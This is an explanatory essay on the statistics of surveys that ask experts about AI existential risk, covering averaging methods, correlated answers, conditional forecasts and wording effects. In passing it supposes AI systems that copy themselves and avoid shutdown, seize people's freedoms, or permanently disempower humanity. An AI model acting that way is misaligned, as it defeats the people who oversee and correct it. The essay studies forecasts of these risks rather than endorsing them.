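| Nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task | 62.5% |
| AGI receives inputs that give it the power to do great damage | 85.1% |
| Its power grows until it permanently disempowers almost all of humanity | 57.0% |
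| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% |
| Product of the six averages | 18.7% |

When Bates asked directly for the overall probability, the average answer was 23.2%. He thought both figures hid how much people disagreed about the steps, so he borrowed a method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord on the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations). For each of 5,000 simulated forecasts, he drew one answer at random for each of the six steps, so the answers could come from different respondents, and multiplied them.

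About half of the simulated forecasts were below 3%, and about 5% were 50% or higher. Bates explains that a high answer can't offset a low one earlier in the chain. Four answers of 60% followed by one of 10% multiply to about 1%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't change the product. His headline estimate, the geometric mean of the simulated forecasts, was 1.6%. He later specified that he had taken the geometric mean of the odds. To calculate this, an analyst converts each probability p to odds, p ÷ (1 − p), multiplies the n odds together, takes the nth root, and converts the result back to a probability.

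Most of the fall from 18.7% to 1.6% comes from the choice of average. When an analyst draws an answer for each step independently, the covariances are zero on average, so the mean of the products equals the product of the means. Uncertainty about the steps makes the results more skewed but doesn't lower their mean. One critic calculated that the simple mean of the simulated forecasts was 9.65%, so the simple means of the six steps must also multiply to about 9.65%. This indicates that the averages in the table aren't simple means. They seem to be geometric means of odds, which are higher than simple means when most answers are high and a few are very low.

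#### The objection on independence

The method combines answers from people who may disagree on every question. A simulated forecast can pair a pessimist's answer on the second step with an optimist's on the fifth, although nobody holds that combination of views. Asking about each step on the condition that the earlier ones have happened doesn't solve this problem, because it only accounts for how each person thinks the events are related. The simulation also requires information about how people's answers to one question relate to their answers to the others.

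This can matter a lot, as in a hypothetical survey of two respondents where one gives 90% at each of the six steps and the other gives 20%.

| Invented | Each person's answers kept together | Answers drawn separately |
|---|---|---|
| Simple mean of the products | 26.6% | 2.8% |
| Share of products below 3% | 50% | 89% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.8% | 0.6% |

Drawing the answers separately cuts the mean to about a tenth and makes low risks look far more common, but it hardly changes the geometric mean. A geometric mean of probabilities wouldn't change at all, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and the total across respondents is the same whoever gave each answer. Correlated answers are therefore a serious problem for Bates's claim that low-risk forecasts are the most common, but probably a smaller one for his 1.6%.

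Bates acknowledged that the method is "incredibly brittle to correlated parameters". His example was that simulating a human brain might turn out to be the best route to AGI, which could also make alignment easier. After some early experiments, he thought the objection wasn't fatal, but that fixing the problem needed a better statistician. Because the respondents to his own survey answered questions about the whole chain, he could more simply have multiplied each person's six answers and looked at the distribution of the products.

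The steps can also be correlated with each other. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025) examines a model by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne in which humanity is destroyed only if several layers of protection all fail. Grossi argues that someone with no reason to favour any outcome should give destruction a higher probability than the model first suggests, because of how the layers are related. In an invented example with four layers that each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they are independent and 50% if one flaw defeats them all. Conditional questions can capture this only if respondents raise their answer for the fourth layer after imagining that the first three have failed.

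A related objection is that an analyst can make any risk look small by adding uncertain steps. Bates tested this by merging the steps into four. The geometric mean hardly changed, although very low-risk forecasts became somewhat rarer. He also found that the skew almost disappeared when he varied each of Carlsmith's original answers by no more than 1%. Neither test covers routes to disaster outside the chain. The model assumes a single AGI, and Bates conceded that it would misrepresent the danger if containing one system did not contain the next.

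#### The objection on geometric means

Other critics accepted the simulation but rejected the 1.6%. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin to choose between two biased coins, one that lands heads 99% of the time and one that lands heads 1% of the time. The chance that the chosen coin lands heads is 50%, the simple mean. The geometric mean is 9.9% for heads and also 9.9% for tails, so the two outcomes would have a total probability of about 20%.

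Bates replied that he had averaged odds, which gives 50% for this example. But that matches the simple mean only because 99% and 1% are equally far from 50%. If the two possible chances are 49% and 1%, the simple mean is 25% and the geometric mean of odds is 9%. Someone who believes the chance of heads is 9% will refuse a bet that pays $80 on heads and loses $20 on tails. But if a new toss chooses between the two coins each time, taking the bet repeatedly will gain $5 per bet on average.

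The critics accepted that geometric means can be useful for pooling forecasts from different people, but objected to using one after Bates had turned those forecasts into a distribution of possible risks. Bates said that he only weakly preferred the geometric mean, and that it was unclear whether his simulated results still counted as forecasts or had become more like possible outcomes. He thought the distribution mattered more than any single average, because a funder might want different plans for low-risk and high-risk worlds.

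The critics' argument is stronger on the headline number. If the official is deciding how much to spend on prevention and treats each simulated risk as equally likely to be right, her expected loss depends on the simple mean of those risks. That mean is 9.65% in Bates's simulation, and might be higher if each person's answers were kept together.

Another weakness of the claim that we probably live in a low-risk world is that it assumes one of Bates's simulated forecasts describes the true risk, and that each is equally likely to be the one. Without that assumption, his distribution shows only how much his respondents' answers differ after he has recombined them. The same overall risk can be spread across possible worlds in different ways. Suppose someone picks an urn at random and has a 10% chance overall of drawing a dangerous ball from it. Half the urns could carry a 9.9% risk and half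 a 10.1% risk, or 90% of them could carry a 0.1% risk and the other 10% a 99.1% risk. Most urns are very safe in the second arrangement, but the overall danger is the same.

### Choosing an average for very spread-out answers

The choice of average matters even for a single question when answers differ by many orders of magnitude. In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Some of the 88 superforecasters answered exactly zero, and the highest answer was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero answer. Five invented answers show how three common averages behave with such a wide spread.

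| Invented answers | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001%, 0.01%, 0.4%, 3%, 30% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.06% |
| The same, with the lowest raised to 0.01% | 6.7% | 0.4% | 0.35% |
| The same as the first row, with the highest raised to 60% | 12.7% | 0.4% | 0.07% |

The mean depends almost entirely on the most worried person. The geometric mean depends heavily on the least worried person, and rises sixfold when that person's estimate rises from one in 100 million to one in 10,000. Few people can reliably tell such small probabilities apart, so this sensitivity is a drawback. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either person's estimate is, so it is stable but doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are.

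A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero, so an analyst has to replace it with another number. Bates changed 0% to 1% and 100% to 99%. This was a fairly mild adjustment in his survey, where the average answer to every step was above 50%. In the XPT, the same change would give the superforecasters who considered extinction impossible a higher estimate than the median superforecaster's. Any smaller replacement is also arbitrary, and the result can depend on it more than on all the other answers.

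There is a good argument for extremizing, which means pushing an average forecast towards 0% or 100%. Suppose two forecasters start from even odds, see unrelated pieces of evidence, and each conclude that an event has a 10% chance. Someone who knew both pieces would multiply the two odds of 1 to 9 and get a probability of about 1%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves that when forecasters hold different information, a small push of this kind is more likely to improve the average than to worsen it. The proof applies to an average closely related to the mean of log odds.

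The argument is weaker for AI extinction, because forecasters have read much of the same published material and may disagree mainly about how to interpret it. Two people who each say 10% after reading the same report don't have twice as much evidence as one of them. Even a perfect pooling method would estimate the risk itself, but the official may only want to know what researchers believe.

For that purpose the median is the best single figure, as long as she reports the quartiles with it. The mean is better for calculating an expected loss if she gives every respondent's answer equal weight, and it's the only one of the three averages that works with the covariance formula and both limits on "at least one". The geometric mean of odds is suitable when forecasters have different evidence and few of their answers are near zero. In the first row of the table, the mean is over 100 times the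 geometric mean, so with answers as spread out as those in the XPT, she should publish more than one average and state which she used in each calculation.

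## What answers from the same respondents show

The official has had to use ranges and assumptions because the published results don't show which answers came from the same person. Data that link each person's answers would let her directly calculate what she wanted to know, as she can in an example with six invented respondents.

| Invented respondent | Expected year of advanced AI | Chance it exists by 2100 | Chance of catastrophe, if it does | Implied overall risk |
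|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 95% | 40% | 38% |
| 2 | 2035 | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| 3 | 2040 | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 4 | 2045 | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 5 | 2060 | 70% | 10% | 7% |
| 6 | 2080 | 60% | 2% | 1.2% |

Four people expect advanced AI by 2045, and four give catastrophe at least a 10% chance if it arrives. Those totals would allow two, three or four people to be in both groups, but the rows show that three are. The rows also show that the median chance of catastrophe is 15% among the four who expect AI by 2045 and 6% among the other two. The last column gives each person's overall risk, the product of their two probabilities, which averages 12.9%. The figures on ESPAI's net optimists and the ratios from LEAP's ninth wave were also calculated from linked answers.

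A correlation summarises how two sets of answers vary together, on a scale from −1 to 1. For people with answers x and y, and averages x̄ and ȳ:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

In the table, respondents' expected year and their chance of catastrophe are negatively correlated (r = −0.67), so those who expect a later year tend to give a lower chance of catastrophe.

### Dates and risk among summit attendees

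A real correlation between these two beliefs comes from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. The organisers surveyed the attendees that February, and 59 agreed to publish their answers. The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The median date for a 50% chance of AGI, which the organisers defined as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, was 2033.

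Respondents who gave later AGI dates tended to give lower risk estimates, with a correlation of −0.25. A linear relation with dates accounts for about 6% of the variance in risk estimates. The risk estimates had a standard deviation of 24 points, so this relation predicts a risk about 6 points below average for someone whose date is one standard deviation later than average.

To find the 95% interval for a correlation, an analyst converts it to a scale on which the sampling error is roughly normal, adds the margin there, and converts back:

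z = ½ ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)), with a margin of 1.96 ÷ √(n − 3)

Here z is −0.255 and the margin is 0.262, which gives an interval for r from −0.48 to 0.01. The data are consistent with anything from a moderate tendency for people who expect AI sooner to see more danger, to no relation. They are not consistent with a very strong relation, or with people who expect AI later being clearly more worried. The interval is approximate because the risk estimates are skewed.

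Even this wide interval would help the official. In the example where 40% of researchers say "near" and 70% say "dangerous", the totals allow an overlap of 10% to 40%. The Gaussian copula would narrow that to between about 28% and 35% if she assumed that the association among researchers is in the range that the attendees' answers allow.

The organisers also asked whether the community working on these risks should direct more or fewer resources to each of several problems, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). For takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, the average was −0.14. People who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources, while those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. An average near zero can result from a split like this as well as from everyone answering "about the same". For example, if 27 people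 averaged +0.4 and the other 32 averaged −0.6 (invented figures), the overall average would be −0.14.

Groups this small can also differ by chance. If the answers within each group had a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error on the difference between groups of 27 and 32 people would be about half a point either way. Respondents may also have interpreted the wording differently. One critic suspected that some attendees voted for more of everything, while others assumed that a fixed budget had to be split among the problems. One attendee described rating problems mainly by how neglected they were. A low score for misaligned AI could therefore come from someone who considers it the greatest danger but thinks it already gets plenty of attention.

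The same critic objected to how the organisers chose attendees. In his view, the organisers invited people partly because those people already shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by central figures in that circle, polled them, and then presented the results as agreement among leaders in the field. He guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking on AI safety. The organisers accepted that attendees shared a focus on existential risk, but thought the memos had less influence than he implied. They had recommended some memos at first, but soon switched to ranking them by attendees' votes. They also thought many people had probably answered before reading the memos, though they didn't have full data on this.

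The reply deals better with the memos than with the invitations, and the invitations affect the correlation as well as the averages. Suppose people attend only if they think AI is either very near or very dangerous. Then the attendees with late dates will mostly be people who see great danger, which weakens any tendency for late dates to go with low risk. A narrow spread of dates also weakens a correlation. All the attendees' dates fell between 2027 and 2045, and dates among AI researchers in general vary far more. If a wider population had dates u times as spread out and the same straight-line relation, its correlation would be

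r′ = u × r ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = −0.25 and u = 2, this gives −0.46. The relation between dates and fear could therefore be stronger among researchers than among the summit attendees, though the attendees' answers can't confirm this.

### Familiarity and concern in Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examined whether experts who know more about AI safety are more worried. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their familiarity with four AI safety terms on five levels, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and their agreement with nine statements from 1 to 5.

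One of the terms was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Respondents who were more familiar with it tended to agree less that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated (correlation −0.23). If all 111 people answered both questions, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from −0.40 to −0.05. The association is probably real in this sample, but it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in agreement with the statement.

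Splitting respondents into two groups makes the relation look larger. Among people familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Since 23% of the sample was familiar with the term, the 15% is about 4 people out of 26. The difference of 26 percentage points has a margin of error of about 17 points.

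Differences between professions could produce much of this association. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. All nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that they come from just seven people. Suppose safety researchers rated their familiarity two levels above everyone else, and familiarity had a standard deviation of 1.3 (invented figures). Agreement with the statement had a standard deviation of 1.19. Even if familiarity and concern were unrelated within each profession, the correlation in the whole sample would be

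0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × (−1.7) ÷ (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.18

That is most of the −0.23. Calculating the correlation without the safety researchers would show whether anything remains.

Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research more than from disagreement with it. The correlation fits that explanation, but it would also appear if people who were already worried went on to read the literature. Field also points out that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond.

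The survey did include an experiment that bears on cause. Field randomly gave respondents one of four short readings: three warnings about advanced technology and one ordinary news article. Respondents rated their agreement with the nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. A short passage is also a weak test of how years of familiarity might affect concern.

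Some respondents accepted roughly the idea of instrumental convergence without being familiar with the term. In the sample, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AI. By the Fréchet bounds, at least 14% were in both groups. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of the term, but 21% is the share who knew it at least a fair amount.

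The linked answers also help answer a question that ESPAI's published totals left open, whether worried researchers want slower progress. Respondents who wanted to build AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 out of 5 on average, while those who wanted never to build it rated it 1.8. The correlation between views on how serious the risk is and views on when to build AGI was one of the strongest in the survey. This is a reason to prefer estimates of the overlap in the 2024 ESPAI results that are above 17%, the figure that independence would give.

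### Estimates with and without a future event

If unfamiliarity were the main cause of disagreement, long discussion should reduce it. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this in April and May 2023 with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100. The 11 concerned participants were mostly AI safety researchers. Over eight weeks, both groups read, debated online and held video calls in pairs. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

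| Chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned group | 25% | 20% | 2.4–55% |
| Sceptical group | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001–2% |

An existential catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. After two months, the least worried member of the concerned group still gave a higher probability of such a catastrophe than the most worried sceptic did. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to governments and the public taking AI risk more seriously, not to the sceptics' arguments. In a final questionnaire, each side summarised the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

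The participants also proposed events that might change their minds, most of which would be settled by 2030. For each one, they gave the chance that it would happen and their estimate of catastrophe if it did. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask for the estimate if the event did not happen, because the rules of probability determine it. If p is a person's current estimate, c the chance of the event and p₁ the estimate if it happens, the estimate if it doesn't is

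p₀ = (p − c × p₁) ÷ (1 − c)

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster puts the risk at 20%. She sees a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown, in which case she would raise her estimate to 28%. If this doesn't happen by then, she has to lower her estimate to (20% − 0.35 × 28%) ÷ 0.65 = 15.7%, so that the average of the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, equals her current 20%. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she should already have raised it.

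The event's value to her is the share of her uncertainty that she expects its outcome to remove. Uncertainty here means entropy, H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is zero when she is sure either way and largest at 50%.

share of uncertainty removed = [H(p) − c × H(p₁) − (1 − c) × H(p₀)] ÷ H(p)

For this forecaster the share is about 2%, similar to the value of the better questions for the real concerned group. Learning the answer would move her forecast by 4 to 8 points but leave her nearly as unsure about the century as before.

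The question that most narrowed the gap between the groups was whether METR or a similar organisation would find such abilities by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues measured this by comparing pairs of one concerned and one sceptical participant. The median pair's estimates differed by 22.7 percentage points, and the pair expected the answer to reduce the difference to about 21.5 points. The question therefore explained about 5% of the disagreement.

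Twenty such questions wouldn't necessarily explain all of it, because the events are probably related. If AI can avoid shutdown, for example, it is more likely that it can also write and deploy other AI systems. The participants gave estimates for one event at a time, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists the correlations between the events among its open questions. Arithmetic also partly explains the low figure. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't give more than a 10% chance to any event that would raise it to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself put the overall risk above 0.1%.

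The groups also largely agreed that powerful AI will arrive. The median chance that AI will outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned. They differed greatly over when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median of 2450 for the sceptics and 2045 for the concerned. They gave fairly similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years. A single question about the risk by 2100 therefore makes a disagreement about timing look like one about danger alone.

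In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for better forecasting questions by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters. They asked each which events would change their estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight sceptical superforecasters and 11 concerned experts then rated a selection of them. Among questions about events that could happen by 2030, the most informative for both groups was whether AI systems would take basic freedoms from many people in some country, for instance by freezing their assets or keeping them from voting.

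| | Average risk now | Factor if the event happens | Implied risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25% | 13.4 | 3.4% |
| Experts | 16.8% | 1.9 | 32% |

The last column applies each factor to the group's average, so it doesn't describe any one person. The event would widen the gap between the groups from about 17 to 29 percentage points, but it would reduce the ratio of the experts' estimate to the superforecasters' from 67 to about 10. A coherent person who would multiply her estimate by 13.4 if the event happened can give the event at most a 7.5% chance (1 ÷ 13.4).

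By the same measure of uncertainty, this question removed on average 3.6% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The most informative question, due by 2050, removed 6.3%. It was about AI causing deaths on a large scale and society failing to respond effectively. Interview questions due by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular ones from forecasting websites (p = 0.025). But McCaslin and colleagues warn against relying on the rankings, because so few people rated the questions and asking for conditional probabilities is still fairly new. Raters also disagreed widely. Many of the top questions scored higher because of a single strong opinion, and every question had at least one rater who learned little or nothing from it.

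### Individual change between LEAP's waves

In these studies, people imagined how they would change their minds. A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, can show whether they actually do. An example with five invented forecasters illustrates why a series of medians cannot.

| Invented forecaster | Date given in the first wave | Date given in the second wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2030 | 2045 |
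| 2 | 2035 | 2030 |
| 3 | 2040 | 2060 |
| 4 | 2045 | 2035 |
| 5 | 2060 | 2040 |

The median is 2040 in both waves, and the mean and quartiles are also unchanged, because the second wave contains the same five dates, given by different respondents. Every respondent's answer nevertheless changed by between 5 and 20 years.

LEAP's eighth wave repeated a question from its first wave, nine months earlier, about AI's effect on society by 2040. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their impact. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Multiplying each level by its probability and adding the results gives a panellist's expected level.

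Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Some individual forecasts moved much more, in both directions. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 15% of participants (about 40 people) raised their forecast by more than one level, 11% (about 29 people) lowered it by more than one, and the other 74% stayed within one level. A reader who saw only the averages couldn't tell that some panellists had come to expect much less from AI.

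Some of this movement is probably noise, since few people would give the same distribution twice even if their beliefs hadn't changed. Suppose each answer varies at random around a person's settled view with a standard deviation of 0.6 levels (an invented figure). The difference between two answers then has a standard deviation of 0.6 × √2, or 0.85, and about 24% of people would move by more than one level without changing their minds. The observed share who moved that far was 26%. Noise is a weaker explanation for the average rise, because random errors mostly cancel out across a group.

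A panel could also show whether the people who move their predicted dates earlier are the ones who become more afraid, which the trend across ESPAI waves couldn't show. The institute would have to ask the same people about both dates and catastrophe more than once, then correlate the changes in their two answers across respondents. Noise would be a greater problem than in a single wave, because each change contains the errors of two answers.

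### Errors that shrink or create correlations

Random error in the answers makes a correlation smaller. If the errors on two questions are unrelated to each other and to people's real views, they add to the spread of the answers without adding to the way the two vary together. The formula for this shrinkage, called attenuation, is

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

The reliability of a question is the share of the variation in its answers that comes from real differences between people. If two questions have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, the observed correlation between their answers is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of 0.7 × 0.6, or about 0.65. A true correlation of −0.50 therefore appears as about −0.32.

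The summit's survey probably had errors of this kind. Some attendees didn't count a future as disempowerment if AI systems ran it according to human values, so two people who expected the same future could give different risks. If the reliabilities were again 0.7 and 0.6, which is only a guess, the correlation of −0.25 would imply a true one of about −0.39. Dividing the limits of the interval by 0.65 gives −0.73 to 0.01, so the corrected estimate is stronger but no more certain, and a correlation of zero is still possible.

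Habits of answering can have the opposite effect, because they produce the same error on both questions. For example, some people write 50% when they have no idea. Suppose one respondent in ten does this on two questions about unrelated risks. Suppose also that the others' answers average 10% on each question, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points and no correlation. The correlation in the whole sample is then 0.62, all of it due to the people with no opinion. An analyst can check for this by recalculating the correlation without those who answered 50% to both questions, although 50% may be some people's actual estimate.

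Similarly, people who tend to agree with any statement would raise the correlations between those of Field's nine statements that express scepticism about AI risk. They would also weaken the negative correlation between a sceptical statement and one that expresses worry, so a clear negative correlation is better evidence of a consistent outlook. To allow for people who give generally high or widely spread ratings, McCaslin and colleagues also compared each rating with the same person's average across all questions. This adjustment removes real differences between people along with their rating habits.

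Small samples add to all these problems. The conditional-trees study had 11 experts, and with that many respondents, an observed correlation of −0.25 would have a 95% interval from −0.74 to 0.41.

Even a precise correlation wouldn't show why people believe what they do. Attendees who expect AGI early may see more danger because there is less time to prepare, or they may have picked up both views from the same colleagues. Colleagues seem to influence views about risk. For the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative events was respected alignment researchers changing their minds about the risk. The median concerned participant would put the risk at 6% if that happened and at about 32% if it didn't.

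A person's estimates with and without an event reflect their reasoning more closely than a correlation across people does, but they aren't statements about cause either. A forecaster might raise her risk estimate after learning that a government had passed strict AI rules, because she takes them as a sign of trouble, even if she thinks the rules themselves reduce the danger. Such estimates can also point the opposite way from a correlation across people. At the summit, people who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risks. But one concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration said that a year of economic growth above 15%, which he would take to mean that AGI had arrived, would lower his estimate, because humanity would have survived that year.

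## Testing whether the questions measure beliefs

The calculations so far have treated people's answers as their beliefs. But a respondent may misread a question, or may have no view until asked for a number, in which case the answer can depend heavily on the wording. Survey designers have several ways to check for these problems. Most can show that a question is unreliable, but few can show which answer is closest to what people believe.

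### Listening to people as they answer

In a think-aloud interview, a test respondent takes the survey in front of a researcher and explains how they interpret each question and choose an answer. Grace reports that AI Impacts used these interviews to test and improve ESPAI's questions. For the questions added in 2023, the interviewees were AI researchers and students.

These interviews are good at revealing misreadings the designer never imagined, such as the one later discovered in LEAP's scenario question. But designers can hold only a few interviews, too few to show reliably how common a misreading is. If one person in ten misreads a question, there is a 59% chance (0.9⁵) that none of five interviewees will misread it, and a 12% chance that none of twenty will.

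Some misreadings show up only in the final data. In 2023, AI Impacts asked how much less AI progress there would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing or other inputs. Sandkühler and colleagues saw many more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected, and suspect that some people misunderstood the question. Other respondents gave a calendar year, such as 2033, when AI Impacts had asked for a number of years, but those answers were easy to correct.

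People can also understand every word of a question but interpret it differently. A researcher who says that a scenario deserves "extreme concern" may think it especially likely, especially disastrous, or both, and Sandkühler and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't separate these. The extinction question is similarly ambiguous because it asks for a single probability that covers both extinction and any similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Some respondents' written comments mentioned outcomes other than extinction, and Grace sees some evidence that literal extinction makes up only a small part of the probability they gave. Think-aloud interviews could show what people have in mind when they answer, but measuring the probability they assign to extinction alone would require a separate question.

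### Tasks and occupations

In a split ballot, the organisers give different versions of a question to randomly chosen parts of the sample. The groups should hold the same beliefs on average, so any difference between their answers too large to be sampling error must come from the questions. ESPAI's HLMI and FAOL questions work as a split ballot on when machines will outperform people at everything.

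If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do every occupation too, since occupations consist of tasks. For any year t, a coherent respondent who accepts this should therefore have

P(FAOL by t) ≥ P(HLMI by t)

The averages of two random groups should follow the same order, apart from sampling error. ESPAI's results have the opposite order in every wave.

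| ESPAI wave | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The forecasts are much closer together at the 10% level. In 2023, the dates for a 10% chance were 2027 for HLMI and 2037 for FAOL, so most of the gap comes from how long the last tasks or occupations are expected to take.

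Sandkühler and colleagues point out that the questions differ in their assumptions as well as their definitions, since only the HLMI question tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. This difference seems too small to explain the gap by itself. Suppose a respondent gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 if science is undisrupted, and FAOL a 20% chance by the same year (an invented figure). Her answers are coherent only if she gives major disruption at least a 60% chance, because a 40% chance of undisrupted science already implies a 20% chance of HLMI (50% × 40%).

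The questions that came before FAOL may matter more. AI Impacts first asked those respondents when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asked them to name an occupation likely to be among the last to be automated. Jobs in computing and mathematics were the most common choice (91 answers), followed by the sciences (77). Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all occupations. Sandkühler and colleagues suggest two further possibilities based on their question testing. People may think of occupations, but not tasks, as including physical work, or they may take full automation to mean that employers have adopted the machines, despite being told to ignore adoption.

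To separate these explanations, AI Impacts would have to independently vary the definition, the instruction about disruption and the preceding questions, which takes eight versions. Until someone does this, the split ballot shows only that at least one of the two dates is not a good measure of what researchers believe. An official who quotes only 2042 for HLMI makes researchers seem much more confident that advanced AI is near than one who quotes only 2098 for FAOL.

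### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

ESPAI's date questions contain a second split ballot, in which half of the respondents give probabilities for fixed years and half give years for fixed probabilities. Respondents given fixed years put HLMI 17 years later than the other half did in the 2023 wave. They also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 waves, so the effect is not specific to one sample.

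The two versions are not fully equivalent, because asking for the year in which the probability reaches 90% suggests that it eventually will. Someone who doubts this has to object to the question, as some ESPAI respondents did by writing "never" or "infinity". AI Impacts recorded those answers as 100 million years. Respondents given fixed years can express the same doubt with low probabilities.

Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues tried both formats on a different subject in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025). In May 2024 they asked 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults when an AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that it can perceive and feel from its own point of view.

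| Median answer | AI researchers | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed years: chance that such a system existed in 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| Fixed years: chance by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Fixed probabilities: year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |

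Curves fitted to each person's answers showed no significant difference between the formats in people's median forecasts (p = 0.88). But that test compares only the middle of the forecasts, and the raw answers differ at the upper end. Researchers asked for the chance by 2100 gave a median of 70%, while those asked for the year by which the chance would reach 90% gave a median of 2100.

Respondents in the fixed-probabilities group could not answer "never", which probably explains part of this. Dreksler and colleagues warn that the missing option may have made those forecasts earlier and less reliable. They also asked directly for the chance that AI will never have subjective experience, and the median answer was 10% among researchers and 25% among the public. So at least half of the public gave AI a 75% chance or less of ever having subjective experience, and for them the chance does not reach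 90% by any year. Those who saw the fixed-probabilities version still had to give a year for 90%, even though no year matched their belief.

This result doesn't contradict ESPAI's, because it concerns a different subject and the test provides little evidence about the later part of the forecasts. It also doesn't show which of ESPAI's two versions is more accurate. An official who wants the chance of HLMI by a particular year can at least get it directly from the fixed-years answers.

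### Percentages and odds

Changing the answer format made a much larger difference in a public survey that accompanied the XPT. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance of human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up with people from the same sample, it first showed them ten events with known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to give the chance of extinction as "1 in X".

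| Median chance by 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in X", after the examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

When the institute asked for answers in the form "1 in X" and added the examples, the median respondent rated human extinction this century as less likely than a random baby becoming president. Because it made both changes at once, we can't tell from the results which one mattered. Neither method's answers necessarily reflect beliefs. A graduate who has never thought about extinction may only want to say "unlikely", which means giving a small number on a percentage scale but a large number after "1 in".

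If the same thing happens to AI researchers, ESPAI's medians of 5% and 10% could be almost useless as estimates of the size of the risk. Grace thinks this is unlikely. She argues that someone whose real guess is 0.0001%, but who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would write 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also finds it hard to believe that the many answers of 10% or 50% are confused attempts to enter tiny numbers.

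She has a good reply to the worry about rounding. She concedes that many answers of 0% and 1% may stand for much smaller chances, but says this hardly affects the mean and doesn't affect the median. The 2024 results support her. By Hanania's figures, a quarter of respondents gave 1% or less. If they all meant zero, the mean of 18.3% would fall by at most a quarter of a percentage point, and the median would stay at 10%.

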